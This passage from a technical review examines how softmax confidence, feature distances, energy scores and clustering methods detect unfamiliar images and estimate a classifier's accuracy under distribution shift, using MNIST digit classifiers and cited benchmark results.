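The following values, calculated for ten classes, show how length and direction combine.

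| Feature length s | Cosine c | Top probability | Distance to the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.702 | 0.314 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99996 | 0.00005 |

An image with short features in an unusual direction gives an output well outside the tight clusters. If the features are long, the same direction gives an output closer to the corner than that of the typical familiar image in the top row. The formula accounts for why softmax confidence usually works and why it fails far from the data.

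The paper also reports a small-scale test of the filter, in which a convolutional network was trained on MNIST digits shrunk to 9×9 black-or-white pixels. Out of roughly 100 million images drawn at random from the 2⁸¹ possible, the ones with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but had visible features of that digit. This is good evidence that confidence on random inputs is not arbitrary. It is weaker evidence about letters or photographs, because random pixels almost never form connected strokes and edges like theirs.

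The extrapolation theorem covers inputs that are scaled up, which for an image means multiplying its brightness. The paper objects that this is an obvious way to create unfamiliar data in two dimensions but an odd one for photographs. A digit with brighter pixels is arguably still a digit, and most unfamiliar images are not brighter copies of other images. The theorem is still true, but it describes inputs that a user of the classifier will seldom encounter.

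### Overlap or extrapolation?

To find out which cause matters more, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets and tested each on the other four. It compared three scores: the entropy of the output, the entropy after dividing the logits by 10, and the density of the training data at the image's position in feature space, estimated by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training features.

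If dividing the logits raises AUROC, the paper attributes the gain to saturation. If using density raises it further, the paper attributes that gain to extrapolation. It attributes any remaining shortfall from a perfect AUROC to overlap, on the grounds that the unfamiliar images must lie among the training features. The last three columns give the AUROC points lost to each cause.

| Training data | AUROC of entropy | Saturation | Extrapolation | Overlap |
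|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 0.0 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 0.0 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 0.0 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 0.0 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but its density score of 89.3% leaves 10.7, and only that value gives the published mean. Its caption also names saturation as the main cause, which contradicts both the table and the text.)

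On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than extrapolation, which the paper suggests goes against common intuition in the field. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation accounts for more. It made up 3.2 of the 3.7 points the MNIST network lost. The digit classifier's features would therefore often have been enough to recognise these unfamiliar images, but the softmax failed to use the information.

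The table's columns do not separate the causes cleanly. The extrapolation column also includes the effect of ambiguous training images, such as a sloppy 4 that deserves low confidence and so scores like an unfamiliar image. The overlap column includes any error in how the density model fits the features, so the true overlap may be smaller. The MNIST result also comes from tests on clothing, house numbers and photographs. The experiment did not include letters, which may well overlap more with digits in feature space because they share strokes.

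The same paper found almost no overlap in EfficientNet networks that had been trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers or bean leaves. The mean AUROC was 99.0% for the top probability and rounded to 100% for the density score. This conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks had a mean AUROC of 87.4% for the top probability on images from other domains. The two studies used different unfamiliar datasets and may have differed in the amount of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for 300 passes from a high initial learning rate, which may have overwritten much of what the networks had learned before.

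### Does stronger collapse make detection easier?

If familiar features gather at ten points, most of the feature space is empty, so an unfamiliar image should stand out. But a network that discards more of the differences between images may also map more unfamiliar images to those ten points. Recent studies support both expectations.

Harun and colleagues found that stronger collapse helps a network detect unfamiliar images but hurts transfer to new classes. They measured collapse at different layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The strength of collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with success at detection and −0.60 with success at learning new classes. "Transfer" here means training a small new classifier on the network's features with labels for the new classes, whereas a digit classifier applied unchanged to new images gets no such training.

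They then designed networks with two parts. The encoder keeps its features spread out, and the projector that follows it has fixed weights that encourage collapse. The table compares the two parts, with results averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets. The collapse measure is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse. The detection column gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

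| Network and part | Collapse measure | Unfamiliar images accepted | Errors on new classes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

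The pattern is consistent, but the projector also comes later in the network, so depth and collapse change together. Other results in the paper weaken the link between collapse and detection. A projector with one layer had slightly stronger collapse within classes than one with two layers (0.375 against 0.393), but it accepted 87.4% of the unfamiliar images instead of 65.1%. With the small Vision Transformer, the full method improved detection over an ordinary network even though collapse within classes was slightly weaker.

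These results also don't show that tighter softmax clusters help. Harun and colleagues used an energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Unlike the softmax output, this score depends on how high the logits are overall, so it can use information that centroid distance cannot. Even with the best projector, most unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar.

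*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports the opposite effect from a different intervention. Adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each class's features towards their centre, made detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also attributes detection failures to neural collapse, arguing that it compresses the features so severely that the network can no longer register simple geometric structures. Papers also disagree about what earlier work by Haas and colleagues shows. Harun and colleagues cite it as showing that scaling all feature vectors to the same length induces collapse and thereby improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites it as showing that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that the same scaling partly repairs the damage.

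These results may differ because the best detector depends on the geometry of the features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 detection scores on networks trained on four sets of photographs. For every pair of trained networks, the paper measured how much the two networks differed in collapse geometry and in how the scores ranked. The correlation between these differences was 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for three ways of training a convolutional network and 0.59 for a fine-tuned Vision Transformer.

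These correlations mean that similar detectors tend to work best in networks with similar geometry. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier stress that the relationship is not evidence of cause, so it does not show that more collapse improves detection. In their experiments, scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on reconstructing the features did better in less collapsed ones. Simple probability scores, including the top probability, were best at finding errors on familiar data. For unfamiliar images close to the training data, such as letters for a digit classifier, the largest logit and the energy score usually worked best in convolutional networks.

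## Can the clustering of an unlabelled dataset reveal that accuracy has fallen?

A single output far from every centroid may come from one odd image in an otherwise ordinary batch. Someone with a thousand unlabelled images can use all the outputs together to estimate the share of correct predictions. This estimate can be accurate even if nobody can tell which predictions are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel across the batch.

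### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence, which is the mean top probability over the batch. It relies on the classifier being calibrated on that batch, which means that its top probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated classifier correctly classifies 80% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 0.8. Suppose it gives a top probability of 0.9 to 100 images and 0.6 to another 100. It gets 90 + 60 = 150 of the 200 right, or 75%, and the mean top probability is also 0.75.

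The classifier has to be calibrated on the new images, and choosing a temperature on familiar images does not ensure this. The 2018 LeNet's average confidence was 99.1% on the MNIST test images, close to its accuracy of 99.5%, but it was still 82.1% on EMNIST letters, where its true accuracy was zero.

A variant called difference of confidence starts from the accuracy on familiar images and subtracts the drop in mean top probability. For the letters, it gives 99.5 − (99.1 − 82.1) = 82.5%. This method corrects for overconfidence already present on familiar images, but not for overconfidence that appears only on the new ones.

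### Average thresholded confidence

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging their probabilities. It needs some labelled familiar images that the network did not train on. The invented example below has ten such images and ten new unlabelled ones.

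| Familiar image: top probability | Prediction | New image: top probability | Above 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.98 | Right | 0.97 | Yes |
| 0.97 | Right | 0.94 | Yes |
| 0.96 | Right | 0.91 | Yes |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.93 | Wrong | 0.78 | No |
| 0.90 | Right | 0.72 | No |
| 0.85 | Right | 0.64 | No |
| 0.70 | Right | 0.58 | No |
| 0.55 | Wrong | 0.51 | No |

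The classifier gets two of the ten familiar images wrong, so ATC sets the threshold where two of the ten fall below it. Any threshold between 0.70 and 0.85 does this, and the example uses 0.8. Five of the new images are above 0.8, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. For the same images, average confidence would estimate 79% and difference of confidence 71%.

The threshold does not separate right predictions from wrong ones. Among the familiar images, a wrong prediction at 0.93 is above it and a right one at 0.70 is below it, and the two cancel. For any dataset,

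accuracy = (share above the threshold) − (share wrong and above) + (share right and below).

ATC's estimate is therefore exact when the last two shares are equal. The threshold is set to make them equal on the familiar images, and the method assumes they stay equal on the new ones.

Garg and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified classifier with two features. One feature always indicates the right class, while the other usually agrees with it but sometimes indicates the wrong one. If only the frequency of these disagreements changes, ATC estimates accuracy correctly. A rough equivalent for digits would be a new batch with the same kinds of neat and sloppy handwriting in different proportions. Garg and colleagues also show that ATC overestimates accuracy if the range of the reliable feature shrinks instead, so that even the clearest images become less clear.

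The top probability nearly determines an output's distance to the closest corner, so ATC is almost the same as counting the outputs within some radius of the corners. The idea can therefore be applied to the counts that Sikar and colleagues published in 2025. Their classifier is right on 98.46% of the MNIST training images. If the outputs are spread evenly between the radii of 0.3 and 0.5, about the same share of the training outputs lies within 0.47 of a centroid. For each of the other datasets, the share of outputs within 0.47 is then the estimate of the classifier's accuracy on that dataset.

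| Dataset | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Other handwritten digits | 92% | Not published |
| Letters | 80% | 0% |
| Grey photographs | 48% | 0% |

The estimate for the digits is plausible. For the letters, the method's assumption fails completely, because 80% of the images are misclassified and above the threshold, while none are classified correctly and below it. All three estimates are lower than the accuracy on MNIST, so the user would at least have had a warning that something had changed.

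The threshold is also hard to set when the classifier is accurate. This one would make about eight errors on 500 labelled MNIST images, so the threshold would depend on the eight least confident outputs.

### Results on other digits

Garg and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST and estimated its accuracy on USPS, SVHN and QMNIST, a reconstruction of the MNIST test set with additional digits. The table gives the mean gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, before and after they fitted a temperature on familiar images. In the reweighting method, they weighted the familiar images so that the network's confidence on them matched its confidence on the new images, then measured the weighted error.

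| Estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 21.2 | 14.8 |
| Difference of confidence | 20.2 | 14.6 |
| Reweighting by confidence | 18.5 | 16.0 |
| ATC with the top probability | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| ATC with entropy | 3.1 | 3.5 |

ATC is clearly the best of these methods. But the averages may understate every method's error, because QMNIST closely resembles MNIST and its accuracy should be easy to estimate. If the error on QMNIST were zero, the mean error on USPS and SVHN would be 1.5 times the average in the table. That would be about 22 points for average confidence and 3.6 for ATC with the top probability after fitting the temperature.

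Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, give separate figures for USPS and SVHN. They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and first used hand-chosen thresholds, estimating accuracy as the share of images above the threshold.

| | SVHN | USPS |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5% | 64.1% |
| Share with top probability above 0.7 | 10.1% | 43.6% |
| Share above 0.8 | 8.0% | 37.2% |
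| Share above 0.9 | 7.0% | 32.9% |
| Linear regression on features | 26.3% | 50.1% |
| Neural network regression on features | 27.5% | 64.1% |

Here confidence understated accuracy. At least 20% of the USPS images had a top probability of 0.7 or less but were still classified correctly, so a program that deferred every image at or below that threshold to a person would have rejected many good predictions. The shares do show that accuracy was low on both datasets and lower on SVHN, but none of the thresholds gives a good estimate of either accuracy. On photographs, with a different network, the typical error across three datasets was 1.5 points with a threshold of 0.7 and 7 points with a threshold of 0.9. A user without labels for the new data could not have known which threshold to choose.

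The two regressions in the table estimate the relationship between shift and accuracy from artificial datasets. Deng and Zheng made 3,000 altered copies of the MNIST test set by replacing the backgrounds with patches of photographs and applying three of six transformations, such as rotating the images or changing their brightness. They knew the labels, so they could calculate the classifier's accuracy on each copy. They also used the Fréchet distance to measure how far the mean and covariance of each copy's features were from those of the training images. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance grew, with a rank correlation of about −0.91.

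The linear regression uses only this distance, while the neural network also uses the feature statistics themselves. The neural network's estimate for USPS is almost exact, but two real datasets are too few to show that the network is reliable. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that their regressions would still return an accuracy estimate for a dataset with entirely different classes, and that this estimate would be clearly wrong.

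A relationship learned from one kind of shift can fail on another. Garg and colleagues tested this with photographs grouped into broad classes, where the new images came either from the same subgroups as the training images or from new ones (different breeds of dog, for example). They fitted a line relating difference of confidence to accuracy, using new images from the same subgroups. On new subgroups of one dataset, the line reduced the mean error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without being fitted to any shifted data. ATC was also less accurate on new subgroups than on familiar ones. On that dataset, the version using entropy and a fitted temperature had an error of 4.2 points on familiar subgroups and 11.4 on new ones. For a digit classifier, a new subgroup might be 7s with a crossbar when all the training 7s lacked one.

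### Newer comparisons

*ALSA* (2025) proposed two estimators that use logits instead of softmax outputs and compared them with older ones on photographs. The table includes COT (confidence optimal transport), which also accounts for how the predictions are spread over the classes. Errors are again in percentage points. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newly collected test sets, and the C versions contain artificially damaged images.

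| New data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA-E | ALSA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100C | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 6.6 |

A different estimator has the smallest error on each dataset. ATC is more accurate than average confidence on all four and close to the best on three, so it is still a sensible first choice. The ranking on a new dataset would be hard to predict.

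*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared one setting per classifier with separate settings for each class. In one test, with only the two rarest classes, estimating accuracy from average confidence gave an error of 15.1 points. A single temperature reduced this to 9.8, and a separate temperature for each class reduced it to 4.4. ATC's error barely changed, from 3.2 with one threshold to 3.1 with separate thresholds. Separate settings could matter for the digit classifier because its 8s are much less tightly clustered than its 1s, so a batch with many 8s would look unfamiliar even if the handwriting were the same.

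### How predictions spread over the digits

Average confidence and ATC ignore which digits the classifier predicts. If it labels every image in a varied batch as an 8, with a top probability of 0.99, both methods give a high accuracy estimate, even though the identical labels are a reason to doubt it. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) adds dispersity, the spread of predictions over the classes, as a second signal.

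The nuclear norm combines the two signals in a single number. It is the sum of the singular values of a table that holds the softmax outputs of N images, with one row for each image and one column for each of the K classes. The singular values measure how far the rows extend in each independent direction. Dividing the sum by √(NK) gives a score of at most 1.

Suppose all outputs are exactly at corners, with nₖ images at the corner for class k. The singular values are then the square roots of these counts, and the score is

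(√n₁ + √n₂ + … + √n_K) / √(NK).

The following scores are for ten digits.

| Outputs | Average confidence | Nuclear norm score |
|---|---|---|
| At the corners, equally many at each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| At the corners, 15% at each of five and 5% at each of the others | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| At the corners, half at each of two | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| All at one corner | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| All flat | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the classifier predicts every digit equally often, always with top probability m and the remaining probability split equally among the other digits, the score is exactly m, so the nuclear norm adds nothing to average confidence in this case. The two measures differ when the predictions favour some digits, but the table shows that mild imbalance has little effect.

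The score would detect the extreme failure of entropy minimisation, where every image gets the same digit. It would also give a false alarm for a batch that contains only 0s and 1s, and it would fail to flag letters if the classifier's outputs for them were confident and spread across all ten corners. Using the score to judge accuracy requires assuming that the new batch contains a reasonable mixture of digits.

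### Detecting a shift without measuring harm

An alternative to estimating accuracy is to test whether the new outputs could plausibly come from the same distribution as the familiar ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to do this and got the best overall results from black-box shift detection, which needs only a classifier's outputs.

For each digit, the method uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the probabilities the classifier gives that digit on the familiar and new images. For every value v, the test finds the share of each set with a probability of at most v, and its statistic is the largest difference between these shares. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. Because ten tests give ten opportunities for a false alarm, the method applies the Bonferroni correction and reports a shift at the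 5% level only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

The same test also applies to centroid distances. In the 2025 experiment, 91.8% of the MNIST outputs were within 0.05 of a centroid, compared with 67.8% of the outputs for the other handwritten digits, so the statistic is at least 0.24. With 550 new digits, a difference of about 0.06 would be significant at the 5% level. A few dozen digits would probably have been enough to detect this shift, even though the classifier's accuracy on them is unknown.

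Rabanser and colleagues simulated several shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded how often the method detected each one.

| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some or all images of class 0 removed | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |

Removing the zeros changes how often each digit occurs but not how the classifier treats any image. In the counts that Sikar and colleagues published for the MNIST training set, leaving out every zero lowers accuracy from 98.46% to 98.35%. A large enough sample would still trigger the alarm. The test does not distinguish this tiny loss from a serious one, because a small p-value means that a difference is hard to explain by chance, not that it is large.

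The method also detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets. Many of the most unusual-looking images were 6s, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set. A direct comparison of the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm accuracy. The method also detected a change in photographs of objects on a turntable, where the familiar images showed angles from 0° to 175° and the new ones showed the other side, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

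A test that detects no shift does not prove that accuracy has held up either. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the images can change while the distribution of outputs stays the same, though they consider this unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately. They needed correct labels for some of the new images to find out whether a detected shift was harmful.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that most methods for detecting distribution shift go through the whole familiar sample again for each new batch. The computing time can be a concern for large systems, but it is short with ten probabilities per digit image.

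### The same images with different labels

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every possible shift. Suppose a classifier labels 980 of 1,000 images as 9. If the writers all wrote 9s, accuracy is 98%. But the same pixels could come from 6s scanned upside down, and accuracy would then be at most 2%, because only the other 20 images could have been labelled 6.

The outputs are identical in both cases, so any accuracy estimate based on them must also be identical. An estimate of 98% would be wrong by at least 96 points in the second case, and an estimate of 50% would be wrong by 48 points in both. Features, raw pixels and the outputs of other networks do not help, because they are also the same in both cases.

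A real batch often contains other clues. An upside-down 4 or 7 looks unlike any ordinary digit, so its output would probably be less confident. But suppose an upside-down batch contains equal numbers of 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9. The 0s, 1s and 8s look much the same as before, while the 6s look like 9s and the 9s like 6s. To a good approximation, the outputs form the same tight clusters of the same size, so average confidence, ATC, the nuclear norm and shift detection would all show no change. Accuracy, however, would fall from about 98% to about 59%.

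Garg and colleagues show a general result that holds unless one restricts the kinds of classifier. The labelled familiar data and the unlabelled new images determine accuracy on the new images only if they also determine the probability of each label for each new image. Any information missing from the data has to come from an assumption about the shift.

Researchers often assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the mixture of images changes, but a given image is as likely to be a 4 as before. Under label shift, the proportions of the digits change, but images of each digit look the same as before. Either assumption can be enough to calculate accuracy, but the two can give different answers for the same data.

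Suppose familiar data contain equal numbers of 4s and 9s, and that a fifth of each are ambiguous shapes and the rest are clear. The classifier calls every ambiguous shape a 4, so its accuracy is 90%. A new batch is 72% clear 4s, 20% ambiguous shapes and 8% clear 9s.

| Assumption | Ambiguous shapes that are 4s | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 10% of the batch | 72 + 10 + 8 = 90% |
| Label shift | 18% of the batch | 72 + 18 + 8 = 98% |

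Under covariate shift, half of the ambiguous shapes are still 4s. Under label shift, only a batch that is 90% 4s could produce these proportions, so nine in ten ambiguous shapes are 4s. Nothing in the images or outputs shows which answer is right, but a user might know, for instance, that the new forms contain many more 4s and come from the same writers, which would favour label shift.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing estimators for relying only on the classifier being judged, whose predictions may be biased under shift. It adds guidance from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of data. Such a model might recognise that letters are not digits, which the digit classifier cannot do. Estimates can then handle more kinds of shift, but the upside-down 6s would remain a problem.

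### Clusters away from the corners

A shift can also move a whole cluster away from its corner without breaking it up. If the outputs for 5s in a new handwriting style gather around a point where 3 has a probability of 0.5 and 5 has 0.4, the share of these outputs within 0.05 of a centroid falls to zero, and the classifier labels most of the 5s as 3s. The images still form a group, though, and someone who recognised it could correct all their labels at once.

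The clustering method of Chiaroni and colleagues can make such corrections. For the probability x of one digit, the density that they fit to each cluster, called sBeta, is proportional to

(x + δ)^(α−1) × (1 + δ − x)^(β−1).

The values α and β determine the position and width of the peak. With δ = 0 this is the ordinary beta density, a standard choice for numbers between 0 and 1. Chiaroni and colleagues set δ to 0.15, which stretches the curve beyond both ends of that range and lets it fit outputs piled up close to a corner. They multiply the densities for the ten digits together as if the probabilities were independent, which makes the calculation fast but is not strictly correct, since the probabilities sum to one. They restrict α and β so that each curve has a single peak that is neither flat nor infinitely narrow.

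The method starts with one cluster at each corner and then repeats two steps. It assigns each output to the cluster for which the density at that point multiplied by the cluster's share of the dataset is highest. It then recalculates each cluster's share, α and β from the outputs now assigned to it. Multiplying by the share allows for digits that occur at different rates, whereas K-means tends to favour clusters of equal size.

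Modelling the shape of a cluster can change an image's label. Suppose the classifier almost always gives 3s a probability close to 1 for the digit 3, but gives 5s in the new handwriting anything from 0 to 0.8 for that digit. An output of 0.75 is closer to the centre of the cluster of 3s, and the classifier predicts 3. But that output is far more typical of the 5s, so a model of both shapes can assign the image to the cluster of 5s.

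Once the clusters are final, Chiaroni and colleagues assign each one a digit using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of clusters and corners with the smallest total distance. Giving each cluster the digit of its nearest corner could label two clusters as 3. For example, if the coordinates are the probabilities of 3, 5 and 8, clusters centred at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) are both closest to the corner for 3. Pairing the first with 3 and the second with 5 gives a total distance of 0.91, compared with 1.96 for the reverse, so the algorithm labels the second cluster 5.

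To test the method on digits, they trained a network on SVHN's house numbers and applied it to the 10,000 MNIST test images.

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| The network's own predictions | 69.8% |
| K-means | 68.9% |
| K-means with the KL divergence | 75.5% |
| Ordinary beta densities (δ = 0) | 51.5% |
| sBeta | 76.6% |

The sBeta method corrected a net 680 of the network's 3,020 errors, or a little over a fifth. The simpler KL method also achieved most of this gain. Ordinary K-means did slightly worse than the network alone, probably because it largely repeats the network's predictions when it starts from the corners.

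Part of the improvement came from the one-to-one pairing. When Chiaroni and colleagues used the nearest corner instead, accuracy was 73.5%. But the pairing can lower accuracy if the clusters do not correspond to the classes. On VisDA-C, a harder dataset of objects in 12 classes, clustering from random starting points gave an average accuracy of 50.0% with the nearest corner and 47.2% with the pairing. When clustering started from the corners, the pairing raised accuracy from 53.8% to 56.0%.

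A batch without any 7s would break the pairing's main assumption, because the algorithm must label one of its ten clusters 7. If it has split the 1s into two clusters, it may label one of them 7. In tests with only some of the possible classes present, Chiaroni and colleagues went back to using the nearest corner. They also warn that clustering can fail when there are too few images per class, and that it cannot recover information missing from the outputs. The method would label clusters of letters as digits, and upside-down 6s would stay in the cluster for 9.

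Comparing the new labels with the original predictions can help warn a user that accuracy has fallen. In the MNIST test, the sBeta method must have changed at least 6.8% of the labels, since accuracy rose by that much. However, the number of changes does not measure accuracy, because 23.4% of the images still had the wrong label afterwards. A user also cannot tell from the changes alone whether they are improvements. With the same outputs, ordinary beta densities lowered accuracy by 18 points, which could be measured only with the MNIST labels.

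## Which further checks expose false clustering?

A letter in the tight cluster for 2 can have nearly the same ten probabilities as a real 2. To tell them apart, a check needs information that the softmax output has lost or holds only in its smallest probabilities. The logits, the features, other networks and a person who knows the right answer can each supply some of that information.

### The energy score

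The softmax output does not depend on the overall level of the logits. The energy score does, because it is the logarithm of the softmax formula's denominator:

E = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

Some papers put a minus sign in front of the score, but here a high score marks an image as familiar. The two logit vectors below differ by 5 in every entry.

| Logits for 3, 5, 8 | Softmax output | Energy score |
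|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 6.01 |
| 1, −4, −5 | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 1.01 |

Both images lie at the same point of the simplex, but an energy threshold of 4 would accept the first and flag the second.

The energy score equals the largest logit minus the log of the top probability. An output within 0.05 of a corner has a top probability of at least 0.953, so its energy score is at most 0.05 above its largest logit. Inside the tight clusters, the energy score and the largest logit are therefore nearly the same.

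Training does little to set the level of the logits directly. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sums to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. If that sum starts near zero, the logits of every image also sum to roughly zero. The softmax output then determines the logits, but only through its smallest probabilities. For example, suppose an image's ten logits sum to zero and the largest exceeds the other nine, which are equal, by 8. The energy score is then 7.2. If the gap is 20, the score is 18, although both softmax outputs are very close to a corner of the probability simplex.

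The energy score fails when an unfamiliar image produces large logits. Brightening noise until a ReLU network becomes confident usually raises the energy score too, so the noise looks even more familiar. On ordinary photographs, the energy score is only slightly better than the top probability. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested five networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet and found a mean AUROC of 0.806 for the energy score and 0.792 for the top probability.

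### Distances between features

A distance between features can respond to differences in the many feature directions that do not affect the softmax output.

The Mahalanobis distance also allows for how much the features normally vary. It uses the mean μ_c of each class's features and the covariance Σ of the training features around their class means. The score of an image with features f is the smallest value, over the classes, of

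(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within a class. An image 10 units from the mean in the first feature scores (10/10)² = 1, and an image 5 units away in the second scores (5/1)² = 25. The second image is nearer in ordinary distance but much more unusual. If the last layer gives no weight to the second feature, the softmax output cannot show how unusual that image is.

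Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the k-th closest training image, so they need no assumption about the shape of a class. They require storing the training features, which for the digit classifier are 60,000 × 128 numbers, or about 31 megabytes.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a centroid for each class in feature space. Each class's score falls towards zero as an image's features get farther from that class's centroid. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores can all be low at once. However, an unfamiliar image still gets a high score if its features match those of a digit.

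DUQ's developers trained it on Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST as the unfamiliar data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* includes a similar test of other scores, with a ResNet-50 trained on seven of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes. The unfamiliar images were either the three remaining clothing classes or a pool of MNIST digits, house numbers, textures, photographs and chest X-rays. The table gives the percentage of familiar images that a threshold wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

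| Score | Pool of other images | Held-out clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 19.7 | 75.6 |
| Energy | 15.8 | 77.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 14.9 | 79.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6.3 | 75.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance in DINOv2's features | 1.0 | 63.3 |

The Mahalanobis distance clearly helps with images from other sources. On held-out clothing, every score does badly, and the results varied so much with the choice of held-out classes that the small differences between scores mean little. For a digit classifier, letters are probably more like the held-out clothing case, because they share the strokes and background of digits. Feature distances may therefore help most with photographs, few of which land in tight clusters anyway.

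A score that finds unfamiliar images can be poor at finding errors. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tried to separate its 9,292 correct test predictions from its 708 errors. The AUROC was 0.923 for the top probability but 0.822 for the distance from an image's features to the centroid of the predicted class. A logistic regression on the top probability and entropy reached 0.924, and adding the distance lowered this to 0.881. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 8 errors when ranked by the top probability, 48 when ranked by the distance and 34 when ranked by the regression on all three signals.

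The experiment shows that replacing the top probability with a feature distance can let more ordinary errors through. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) describes earlier work by Xia and Bouganis that found the same trade-off in many detectors of unfamiliar data. The experiment used only one training run and a simple distance that ignores correlations between features. All its images were familiar, so it did not test how well the distance would detect letters.

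### Separating confidence from the rest of the features

CORE is designed to keep both kinds of information. It splits an image's features into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual at right angles to it. For each class, it calculates the average direction of the residual from the training images. It then gives a new image two scores, the image's energy and the cosine of the angle between the image's residual and the average for its predicted class. CORE standardizes both scores using their means and standard deviations on familiar images, then adds them.

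If a letter z has the same logit for 2 as a typical 2, but the rest of its features point in a different direction from those of real 2s, its cosine similarity to them will be low even though the classifier confidently predicts 2.

The residual does not affect the logit for the predicted class, but in a ten-class network with 128 features, up to nine of its 127 dimensions still affect the other logits. The classifier can therefore use part of what Yang, Kim and Bahk say it discards. A very high energy can also cancel out a poor direction, although they describe the sum as flagging an image if either score is unusual. The cancellation could happen with the confident letters that the check should catch.

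The comparison covers two networks trained on CIFAR-100 and three on ImageNet, each with eight unfamiliar datasets. The table shows how much the average AUROC varied between networks.

| Score | Lowest network | Highest network | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.744 | 0.850 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.772 | 0.840 | 0.806 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.448 | 0.836 | 0.727 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.636 | 0.879 | 0.745 |
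| Mahalanobis distance, features scaled to equal length | 0.809 | 0.893 | 0.836 |
| CORE | 0.808 | 0.907 | 0.849 |

The energy score and top probability never perform best, but they vary less than the first two feature distances. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute the nearest-neighbour failures to hubness, where a few training points become the nearest neighbours of many others. This can make an unfamiliar image seem close to the training data.

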